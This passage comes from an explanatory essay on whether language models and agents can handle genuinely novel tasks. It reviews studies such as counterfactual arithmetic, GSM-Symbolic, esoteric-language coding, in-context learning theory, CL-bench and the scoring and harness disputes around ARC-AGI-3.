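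Testers can also take a task that models do well and change one of its rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues did this with 11 tasks. For example, they asked models to add numbers in base 9, write programs in a version of Python that counts from 1 instead of 0, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

The sum 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9, where 7 + 5 makes one nine and three ones, so one writes 3 and carries 1. The method is the same in both bases, so a model that understands addition should be able to use it in either. A model that has mostly memorised sums would tend to answer 62 even in base 9.

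A model might also answer 62 because it hadn't understood the instruction. To check for this, the researchers asked an easier question about each changed rule, such as which number comes next in base 9.

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on familiar tasks and on versions with changed rules. The models did better than chance on most of the changed tasks, but consistently did much worse than on the originals. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual rules.

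The models tested were from 2023, so the size of the drop is out of date. The design also has two limits that apply to models of any date. First, the changed tasks may have been in the training data, as the researchers acknowledged, because base 9 and unusual chess positions both appear on the web. Second, changing a rule can make a task harder for anyone. Most people understand addition but would still be slower and less accurate in base 9.

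Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made a smaller change. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with blanks, then filled in each template in 50 ways. This gave 5,000 problems that require the same reasoning as the originals.

For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the range of scores on the variants. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation. GPT-4o, however, did about as well on the variants as on the originals.

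The result of 21 out of 25 is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models answered the same 100 original problems. If those happened to be slightly easier than the variants, nearly every model would show a drop. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the variants contained larger numbers on the whole. They retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The larger numbers accounted for half of those eight changes.

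A model whose score didn't change significantly may still have been contaminated. With only 100 original problems, a model whose true accuracy is 80% will often score four points too high or too low by chance, so a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected. Still, after the re-analysis, the original study is much weaker evidence of memorisation than it first appeared.

Mirzadeh and colleagues got larger drops in accuracy, of up to 65%, by adding a statement that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

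*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a new version of this experiment. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the problems with added statements, so the new experiment used statements written by Claude Opus 4.6. Across the full set, scores fell by about as much as in the original experiment. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the 945 statements to be truly irrelevant. On those 117, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by no more than two points, which could have been due to chance.

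According to the post, the models had mostly guessed, reasonably, that a detail was there for a purpose. This is convincing for some of the rejected statements, such as the statement that several of a basketball player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three. It is less convincing for the kiwis, because small kiwis still count as kiwis. Using a language model as the judge is also somewhat circular, since it may label a statement ambiguous because language models tend to be misled by it. A better check would be to have people solve the same problems, then keep only the statements they ignore.

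### Programming in languages that almost nobody uses

A tester can also use material so obscure that a developer would have little of it and no reason to collect more. Sharma and Chopra chose five esoteric programming languages, which their inventors designed as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands, Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid, and Unlambda builds everything out of functions. Whitespace programs contain only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like plays. In principle, all five can express any algorithm that Python can.

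The test has 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and each model tries the same problems in every language. Sharma and Chopra tested five models with five prompting methods. All the methods supplied the language's documentation, and some also gave the model the results of running its program and let it revise the program up to five times.

| Language | Projects with its tag on GitHub | Best score of any model |
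|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 had the best result, solving 11.2% of the problems in Befunge-98. These were nine problems, all from the easiest of four levels, and no model solved a harder problem in any of the five languages. Three worked examples in the prompt raised scores by an average of only 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Sharma and Chopra contrast this with an earlier study of Pyth, a language derived from Python, in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples may help more when a model can relate the new language to one it knows.

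The models' mistakes differed between languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 often wrote programs that ran but gave the wrong output. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its attempts broke the language's basic rules and never ran.

The fall from 100% to 11.2% shows that skill at an algorithm in Python doesn't automatically carry over to other languages. Scarcity of training data can't fully explain the fall, because Befunge-98 has far fewer projects than Brainfuck but a higher score, and Whitespace has more projects than Shakespeare but a score of zero. The languages are also difficult by design. An experienced Python programmer would probably struggle with them too, so the result doesn't show that people learn them faster.

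The set-up also limits what we can conclude about agents. It allows only five attempts, which is very few for a programmer in a new language. With more time and freedom, an agent might write a tool that translates a simpler language into Brainfuck and then use it for every problem. The newest model in these results is GPT-5.4, from March 2026, so they don't measure what later models can do.

Obscurity also tends to disappear once a test becomes well known. Sharma and Chopra argue that developers have no commercial reason to train models on these languages. That was true before the test existed, but a company that wants a good score on it now has such a reason, and can generate and check as many Brainfuck programs as it likes.

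### Does novelty matter if training covers everything?

Optimists can respond to all these difficulties by denying that novelty matters. If a company trains a model on nearly every kind of task that people do, a buyer doesn't need to know whether the model could have done those tasks without that training. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can already automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and an exact way to check answers. Companies could extend their training to one field after another until very few were left out.

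For a buyer whose work doesn't change much, this is a good argument. The coverage doesn't even have to be complete. In the CLIP experiments, a model that had trained on many photos needed relatively few drawings to become good at drawings too.

The first difficulty is that collecting knowledge and building reliable checks is expensive, as the ARC Prize Foundation points out, so companies will begin with the fields that repay the investment. Many kinds of work also have no exact check. A program can test whether code runs, but not whether a manager handled a complaint well.

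People, like models, reason better about familiar things, so the foundation exaggerates when it adds that human reasoning is not limited by knowledge of a field. In a well-known experiment, most people fail a logic puzzle about letters and numbers but solve one of the same form about under-age drinking. The difference between people and models is therefore probably one of degree.

Sceptics raise a more serious difficulty, which is that new tasks keep arising. Governments change tax rules, companies adopt new software, and customers make requests that nobody has made before. Suppose training covers 99% of the tasks in a job and a worker does 50 tasks a day. The worker will still meet an uncovered task every two days on average, and some of those may matter most.

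A company also cannot list every task in advance. If jobs drew on 1,000 basic skills and each task used five of them, there would be more than eight trillion possible combinations. A model could handle that many only by generalising from the combinations it had practised to new ones. The argument that broad training coverage makes generalisation unimportant therefore depends on the model being able to generalise.

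Adding a task to the training data also takes time. If an agent can't follow a new tax rule until its developer trains the next version, a bookkeeper who learns the rule in an afternoon has learned it faster, even if the agent later does the work better. To learn faster than the bookkeeper, the agent would have to learn the rule by reading it.

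## Whether learning from a prompt builds a new skill or selects a stored one

When an agent reads a new tax rule and applies it correctly, its weights don't change. It applies the rule using abilities it already had, so it isn't obvious how much it has learned. Researchers explain this kind of in-context learning in two main ways.

The selection account is that training stores many tasks in the model, and the prompt only determines which one it performs. The procedure account is that training gives the model a general method of learning, which it can use to work out a rule from examples even if no training task followed that rule. Sceptics tend to favour the first account and optimists the second.

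Some cases clearly fit the selection account. If a prompt reads "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a good language model answers "dog". The examples only identify the task as translation. They don't give the meaning of "chien", which the model must have learned in training.

### Choosing among stored rules

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gave the selection account a mathematical form. During training, a model has to predict how a document continues, which is easier if it can identify the kind of document. Short biographies, for example, often give a name, a nationality and an occupation, in that order. Xie and colleagues call a hidden pattern like this a concept. When a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", the model can identify the pattern and answer "Polish".

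In their theory, the model's prediction is an average over all the concepts it knows, with more weight on those that fit the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

The last term comes from Bayes's rule, which multiplies each concept's frequency in training by the probability that the concept would produce the examples in the prompt, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

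Suppose a model has stored three rules for turning one number into another. Its training documents contained misprints, so each rule gives its correct answer with probability 0.9 and each wrong answer with probability 0.01. The prompt contains two examples, 3 → 6 and 5 → 8.

| Stored rule | Share of training documents | Result for 3 | Result for 5 | Probability after 3 → 6 | Probability after 5 → 8 as well |
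|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double it | 60% | 6 | 10 | 60% | 2.2% |
| Add three | 30% | 6 | 8 | 30% | 97.5% |
| Square it and subtract three | 10% | 6 | 22 | 10% | 0.4% |

All three rules turn 3 into 6, so the first example doesn't favour any of them. The second example fits only "add three", which gets 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Doubling gets 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006, and the last rule gets 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Dividing each result by the sum of all three gives the final column.

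Now suppose the user's rule is instead "multiply by four and subtract six". This also turns 3 into 6, but it turns 5 into 14, which none of the stored rules does. The second example counts equally against all three, so their probabilities stay at 60%, 30% and 10%, and doubling remains the most likely. Further examples such as 7 → 22 wouldn't change this, so a model that worked only in this way could never learn the user's rule.

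Xie and colleagues assumed that the model had met the concept behind the prompt in training, so their theory doesn't cover new concepts. Under that assumption, they proved that the model's predictions approach the best possible as the number of examples grows, even though a string of unconnected examples looks unlike any training document. The result requires each example to provide enough information about the right concept to outweigh the confusion from the odd format. The proof shows that selection can explain in-context learning when the right concept is stored, but not that models are limited to stored concepts.

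### Carrying out a learning procedure

The best-known version of the procedure account compares in-context learning to gradient descent, the standard algorithm for training neural networks. Gradient descent measures a model's errors on some examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce them.

Take a model with a single weight w, which predicts y = w · x. With N examples and a step size η, one step of gradient descent gives

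new w = w + (η / N) · Σ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ) · xᵢ

Suppose the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, w starts at 0 and η is 0.2. The first step raises w to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, the second raises it to 1.5 and the third to 1.75. The prediction for a new input of 3 is therefore 3 after the first step, 4.5 after the second and 5.25 after the third, approaching the right answer, 6.

Language models are transformers, a type of neural network built around attention layers. An attention layer lets each item in the input collect information from the other items, in proportion to how well they match it. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, noticed that a simplified attention layer can produce the same prediction as a step of gradient descent without changing any weights. For the new input 3, the layer multiplies each example's input by 3, uses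 the result to weight that example's output, and adds up:

0.1 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 3

This is the same prediction as after the first step above. Several layers in a row can carry out several steps.

Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training produces such a layer by training a layer on a stream of random problems of this kind, with ten inputs instead of one. Its predictions almost exactly matched those of one step of gradient descent. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to adjust the data between steps.

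The networks in these experiments lacked softmax, a standard component of attention, and the researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of how full transformers learn. The procedure can find a straight-line rule that never appeared in training, but if the true rule is a curve, a single layer of this kind can only fit a straight line to it.

Real language models use a simpler procedure. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes pairs of attention heads, components of attention layers, that work together to continue a pattern. If a text contains "blarg fimp" and "blarg" appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "fimp" next. This works even for words that were never in the training data, as long as patterns from early in the text hold later on. The paper gives evidence that these heads play a major role in in-context learning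 in both small and large models. When they form depends on the training data, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that longer training sequences delay them.

Induction heads don't fit neatly into either account. The procedure is stored, but what it copies can be entirely new.

### Three experiments with functions

The most informative experiments on this question use small transformers trained from scratch on nothing but numbers.

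Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on linear functions. Each function multiplied 20 input numbers by separate hidden coefficients and added the results. Each training prompt listed inputs and outputs of a new random function, and the model had to predict each output from the examples before it.

Least squares, the best possible method, needs 20 examples to find the function exactly when it has 20 unknown coefficients. The transformer's error on new functions was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

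Garg and colleagues then checked whether the model could have done this by selection. It had seen 32 million functions in training, and using the one closest to the new function would have given an error of about 0.2, hundreds of times its actual error. When the researchers repeated the training with only 10,000 functions, using the closest one would have given an error of about 0.5, but the model still did about as well as before. It must therefore have learned a procedure for finding linear functions.

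Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked how many different functions a model has to see before this happens. They trained transformers on collections of different sizes, made up of linear functions of eight numbers with random noise in the outputs. They then compared each transformer with two ideal learners. One used Bayes's rule to choose among the functions in the training collection, as in Xie and colleagues' account. The other used ridge regression, a standard statistical method that is the best possible here if any linear function might come up.

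With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the ideal selector, doing very well on functions from the collection and badly on new ones. With more functions, it moved towards ridge regression. Longer training on the same functions made the model more of a selector when there were 16,384 functions or fewer, but better at new functions when there were 32,768 or more.

The turning point depends on the network and the problem. It was at about 2,900 functions for a smaller network, and it was higher for problems with more inputs. The ideal selector gets the lowest possible error on the training functions, so the transformer could do well on new functions only by having slightly higher error on the training ones.

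Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested transformers on functions between and beyond the families they were trained on. A model trained on both straight lines and sine waves identified from a few examples which kind it had been given, and predicted well. But its predictions became erratic when the examples came from a weighted average of a line and a wave, unless one of the two strongly dominated. It also failed on waves that oscillated much faster or slower than nearly all those in its training.

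Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data covered than on any basic ability to generalise. Their result is good evidence that a transformer does not automatically combine two things it knows. But their model had trained on only two families of functions, never on combinations, so nothing in its training rewarded learning to add functions together. The Raventós result suggests that a model trained on thousands of combinations might well have learned to make new ones.

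### How later work joined the two accounts

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) treats selection and general learning as two strategies that can coexist in one model. In one of its tasks, the model predicts the colour of the next ball from an urn after seeing earlier draws.

Suppose a model is trained on just two urns, one with 20% red balls and one with 90%, and is then given ten draws from a new urn, five of them red. A pure selector assigns most of the probability to the 20% urn and puts the chance of red on the next draw at 24%. With more draws in the same proportion, its estimate moves closer to 20%. A general learner that allows for every possible mixture estimates the chance from the draws themselves, as (5 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 50%.

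Wurgaft and colleagues found that a transformer's predictions lie between those of a selector, which picks from stored training tasks, and those of a general method, which can learn new ones. A formula with three adjustable numbers could predict almost perfectly where they would fall. The selector fits the training tasks better, but it is more complicated than the general method when there are many tasks to store. Simplicity can matter more early in training, but the better fit can outweigh it later. Models trained on medium-sized collections of tasks therefore learned the general method first and later lost it, which means more training can make a model worse at learning new tasks.

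The variety of training tasks matters as well as their number, because a thousand tasks may be nearly alike. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, represented each linear function as a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. They trained transformers only on functions within a certain angle of one pole, then tested them on functions from all over the sphere. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the models did well on the part of the sphere they had trained on and worse elsewhere, but at larger angles they did equally well everywhere.

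In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface is close to its equator, so the part within 120 degrees of a pole covers about 94% of it, rather than the two thirds the angle suggests. The models therefore generalised only to the remaining 6%, although the far pole is still 60 degrees from the nearest training task. It is more impressive that models trained within 45 degrees, on less than 1% of the surface, already showed some ability on the opposite side.

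Narrow training also helped on familiar tasks with only a few examples. The specialised models beat least squares on these because their training had already narrowed the range of likely answers. A specialised model can therefore learn faster on familiar tasks but fail on others.

Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, complicate the advice to train on as many kinds of task as possible. They derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer and found that greater variety in training can help or harm, depending on how well the training tasks match the test tasks. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves, also for a simplified setting, that with varied enough training a transformer can have almost no error on a task that had zero probability of appearing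 in training.

All these successes involve new functions from a familiar family. For unfamiliar kinds of function, *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers behave as if they take a type of function learned in training and fit it to the examples by gradient descent. If this is right, both accounts are partly true, because the model selects a family of rules and then uses a procedure to find the best rule within it.

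### A language from one grammar book

Agents at work usually have to learn from manuals, regulations and correspondence rather than neat lists of inputs and outputs. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested this kind of learning with Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. In their test, Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), a model translates between Kalamang and English using a grammar book, a word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 pairs of translated sentences. Kalamang is almost absent from the web, so a model is unlikely to have learned it in training.

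One person studied the same materials and took the same test. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation in short sequences of letters. The person scored 51.6 translating into English and 57.0 translating into Kalamang, while the best model results in 2023 were 44.7 and 45.8. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

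This is one of the few direct comparisons of a model and a person who started from the same book. By 2024, the model roughly matched the person when translating in one direction, and a model reads a book far faster than a person. But the comparison included only one person and tested written translation, not conversation.

Later in 2024, Seth Aycock and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit came from the book's translated example sentences and very little from its explanations of grammar. The models they tested had learned mainly by matching new sentences to examples. Matching works for translation, but a new tax rule may come with no examples to match. We can't tell from the 2024 results whether current models make better use of explanations.

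### Learning from documents in CL-bench

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested learning from documents on a much larger scale, with 1,899 tasks based on 500 sets of material. For the material, experts wrote about imaginary legal systems and new programming languages, altered real facts and definitions, or collected very obscure information. A model might have to decide a court case under the laws of an invented country, or find a physical law in experimental data.

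When the researchers removed the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, the ten models they tested in February 2026 solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. So these models could use knowledge they had not stored, but they failed most of the tasks. They did worst, at about 11%, when they had to discover a rule from data or work out how a simulated environment behaved, rather than apply a stated rule.

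The scores understate how well the models performed because the marking is strict. Tasks have 16.6 requirements on average, and a model gets credit only if it meets all of them. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of such tasks (0.92^16.6 ≈ 0.25). About a third of GPT-5.1's failed answers also contained formatting mistakes, which are weak evidence of whether it had learned the material.

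Other mistakes are more relevant. In one task, a model had to plan a drone delivery using the manual for an invented system. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use a command that wasn't in the manual, but it left out the required request for airspace clearance, which the manual included. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the material in 55% of its failed answers and misapplied something in 62%, and some answers had both errors.

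The obvious remedies have not helped much. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026) found that twelve existing methods improved little on giving the model all the material. The paper also traced 95.5% of the specific requirements it examined to something in the task or its material, so unfair questions can't explain most of the failures.

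All ten models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so 23.7% is a poor guide to what agents can do in October 2026. The main results also compare models only with one another. A person who had to read a long legal code and then meet 17 requirements without a mistake would also fail some of the tasks, although Dou and colleagues describe learning from context as something people do naturally.

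Dou and colleagues distinguish knowledge from reasoning. Their tasks supply new knowledge, but the model uses its existing ability to reason with it. A model that judges a case under imaginary laws probably relies on what it learned from real cases about how to apply a law, though it has not selected a stored verdict. A newer test, *CLBench-V* (2026), is meant to separate these abilities for material that includes images, with different levels for finding information, applying it and learning new knowledge from it.

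### Changing the weights during the test

Test-time training goes further than either account by letting the model's weights change. It became prominent through the older ARC puzzles. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) describes one version. For a puzzle with three example pairs, it works like this:

1. Hide the answer to one pair and treat the other two as its examples. Doing this for each pair in turn gives three small practice puzzles.
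2. Make more practice puzzles by rotating and reflecting the grids.
3. Train the model briefly on these puzzles, which adjusts its weights.
4. Use the adjusted model to solve the real puzzle.
5. Discard the adjustment before the next puzzle.

*Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) describes another system from the 2024 ARC competition, where this approach reached 53.5%. The system solved several altered copies of each puzzle, reversed the alterations and took a vote, which multiplied accuracy on the private puzzles by 2.6. Training on each puzzle's own examples then multiplied accuracy by a further three.

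Those models had the same examples either way, so the threefold gain when their weights could change shows that they had not learned everything they could from the examples in their prompts. As with mvakde's altered puzzles, though, some of the gain came from what the developers already knew.

Large reasoning models have since overtaken these systems on the ARC puzzles, but the method could still be useful when an agent needs material for longer than one conversation. *SIEVE* (2026), for instance, studies how to train a model on written material so that the model no longer needs it in the prompt. One of the paper's tests uses the Kalamang grammar.

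### What applies to today's agents

Some findings about small transformers match results from larger systems. Varied training also helped CLIP recognise drawings and helped game-playing agents handle new levels. CL-bench confirms that large models, like Garg's small transformer, can use information that was not in their training.

The turning points are much harder to apply to commercial models. Raventós and colleagues could count the functions in their training data, but nobody knows how to count the tasks in a large part of the internet, so we can't tell whether a commercial model is above or below the turning point for a given kind of task. It may be above the point for programming puzzles and below it for boiler maintenance. In the experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues, longer training made models lose a general method they once had, but nobody has shown that this happens in frontier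 models.

The biggest difference is that the small transformers had to answer in a single pass through the network, while an agent can write out its reasoning, test a guess and correct it. Given points from a line plus a wave, an agent with a programming tool could write a few lines of code to fit both, so the failure that Yadlowsky and colleagues found probably wouldn't stop it. Agents can also keep notes, as Astra did when it recorded the rules of unfamiliar games in its own notation. In *EdgeBench* (2026), frontier agents kept improving on average over 12 hours of work with feedback, and we can learn little about that kind of improvement from the experiments with functions.

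An agent that reasons this way could also find the rule that the selector failed to find, "multiply by four and subtract six". Because the result rises by eight when the input rises by two, it would infer a multiplier of four and then work out what to subtract. It would not have stored that rule, but it would have stored multiplication, subtraction and the habit of comparing differences. People also find such rules using arithmetic they learned at school, and we would still say they had learned something new. A sceptic who says the agent only put familiar parts together would have to say the same of people.

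## First attempts at unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether agents can work out an unfamiliar game on their first attempt, and how many moves they need. The agent has to produce its own examples by choosing moves and watching what happens, whereas a prompt that requires it to work out a rule usually includes examples. At first, the agent may not even know the goal of the game.

### The games

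In ls20, one of the public games, the player moves around a map. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the aim is to bring a symbol to a matching object, transforming the symbol along the way. In vc33, the player shifts volume between objects until each reaches the right height.

A newcomer knows none of this and sees only the 64 by 64 grid. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help.

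The designers limited what a player needs to know beforehand. *ARC-AGI-3* lists the permitted ideas: objects persist and collide, shapes have symmetries and insides, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The games contain no numbers, letters or pictures of real objects, and no conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine rules the player has already met.

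The designers also tried to rule out winning by luck. They tested the games with random moves and aimed for levels that random play would win no more than once in 10,000 tries. They allowed a higher rate for tutorials, and random play wins the first level of the game ls20 about once in 355 tries.

The foundation sorted its 135 games into three sets:

- **Public:** 25 games that anyone can play. They show the format and are easier than the rest.
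- **Semi-private:** 55 hidden games for testing commercial models, with the small risk of a leak that this involves.
- **Fully private:** 55 hidden games for the foundation's own competition.

The hidden games share few rules with the public ones, so practice on the public set should help only a little. But the foundation's check for similar games was lenient, because two games could pass even if half of each solution was the same.

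### From moves to a score

The official score is Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). For each level an agent finishes, the score compares *a*, the agent's number of actions, with *h*, the human baseline for that level:

level score = (h / a)²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, one that needs ten times as many gets 1%, and one that doesn't finish the level gets zero. The foundation squared the ratio because 50% seemed too generous for an agent that took twice as many actions as a person.

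Later levels count for more. The weight of each level is its number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first:

game score = Σ (level number × level score) / Σ (level number)

The overall score is the average over all games. Suppose a game has five levels, and an agent finishes four of them:

| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
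| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | Did not finish | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the game score is 5.5/15, or 36.7%. The agent lost 33.3 percentage points by not completing the last level and another 30 by wasting moves on levels 2 and 4.

An agent that beats the baseline can score more than 100% on a level, within two limits. The first is that its score for the whole game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it finished. In this example that share is 10/15, so the agent couldn't have scored above 66.7%, however fast it finished the first four levels.

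The second limit applies to each level, and the sources state it differently. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* squares the ratio and then caps it at 1.15. The paper's formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a level score of up to 1.32. If an agent reached the cap on the first four levels and needed twice the baseline on the fifth, it would score 85% under the *Scoring Methodology* and 96.5% under the paper's formula. The paper's text gives 115% as the maximum for a level, so the formula is probably a mistake.

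Because of this bonus, an AI can score 100% even if it falls short of the baseline on some level, although ARC Prize says that 100% means matching or beating the baseline on every level. Under the documentation's rule, an agent at the cap on the first four levels could use almost 20% more moves than the baseline on the fifth and still get 100% for the game.

Testing is expensive, so the foundation also stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. This hardly affects the score, since an agent that finished at that point would get only 4% for the level.

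### The people behind the baseline

The human baseline comes from members of the public who played at a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game. They had never seen it before and got one attempt, although they could restart a level. The testers gave people and models the same information, and told neither group that this was an ARC test.

The foundation's figures for the number of participants vary. The paper reports 486 people, who tried 414 candidate games between them. The April 2026 announcement of the human data gives 458, and the report on Astra gives "approximately 500". The foundation excluded some people who had rushed through the games with little effort.

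ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two people finished every level of each game, not that a typical person can finish them all. All ten people who tried the public game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80. Across the public set, players finished 42% of the games they tried. ARC Prize also revised or dropped candidate games that too few people could finish, so the selection partly favoured games that suit people.

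The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If an even number of players completed it, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts. Players who gave up are excluded, so on hard levels the agent is compared with a small and fairly able group. If the official baseline for the last level of the game sp80 uses the published plays, it depends on two people.

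The standard was tougher at launch, when the baseline was the second-best player and a level score couldn't exceed 100%. ARC Prize changed both rules in April after finding that an early choice in one level could rule out the shortest route, so a lucky player might set a baseline that others couldn't match by reasoning. It put the combined effect at about half a percentage point. The baseline is now the median player, which makes no difference on a level that only two or three people completed, because that player is also the second-best. On a level that all ten completed, the baseline moves from second place to sixth.

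OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Alberto, in the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (July 2026), wrote that people reliably score above 90%. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but ARC Prize has published the 342 recordings, so anyone can check the estimate. The estimate is also plausible because in more than half of the attempts the player didn't finish the game, and so scored nothing for the last level, which has the largest weight. Even players who finished lost points on levels where they were slower than the median.

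### Scores from March to September 2026

The scores of commercial models on the semi-private games rose from almost nothing to almost everything in less than six months.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best at launch | 0.37% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Early June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
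| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The first few scores aren't strictly comparable with the later ones. Besides the new baseline, the foundation changed its instructions to the models, as ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The new instructions explicitly invite a model to write notes for later use along with its next move. Retesting the six earlier models would have cost about $40,000, so the foundation left their scores unchanged. A clearer invitation to take notes might have helped those models, but it probably wouldn't have raised a score below 1% to anything like 30%.

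Claude Opus 5's score may slightly understate its ability. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that there was only time to test the model at one setting, which was not the highest. The model also finished five public games that no previous model had beaten.

In July, when the best score was 7.8%, Alberto said the games would be saturated by the end of the year if the trend continued. They were saturated about two months later, at least with one of the two harnesses. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi, in *AI #197*, called the latest frontier model in December 2026. A newer model can improve on Astra's score by only 0.1 points with the Provider Adapter, but by up to 37 points with the Standard harness.

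### What a model may remember

The gap between Astra's two scores has its origin in a dispute from July, when OpenAI wondered why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. OpenAI says the model had finished the much longer game Pokémon FireRed, yet it could barely play these small puzzles. OpenAI looked at the official harness, which at the time worked like this:

1. The harness sends the model the current frame as text.
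2. The model reasons privately, then replies with a move and perhaps a short note.
3. The harness makes the move and keeps the reply, but discards the private reasoning.
4. Once the history exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness removes the oldest messages.

The third step made the model interpret the game again at every move, using only its earlier moves and notes. The fourth step, known as rolling truncation, eventually removed those too. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history holds about 42 frames. The sixth level of vc33 takes a person about 50 moves, so a model that took as many moves could no longer see its first ones by the end.

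OpenAI kept the private reasoning and used compaction instead of truncation, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI didn't publish separate scores for the two changes, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is misleading because the 38.3% is for the public games and the 30.2% is for the harder semi-private ones. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set.

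The Decoder also reports that Chollet, in reply, ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He said this could create a "parity issue" between companies with different settings, but he could accept that if the settings and costs were public. This was a concession, because in March his foundation had planned to use no harness beyond a bare interface for official scores.

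From September, ARC Prize has published two scores, which answer two questions. The Standard harness shows how models compare when they all have the same minimal interface and must decide for themselves what to write down. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model plays with the memory features its own developer designed for it. ARC Prize tested Astra both ways at six levels of reasoning effort:

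| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
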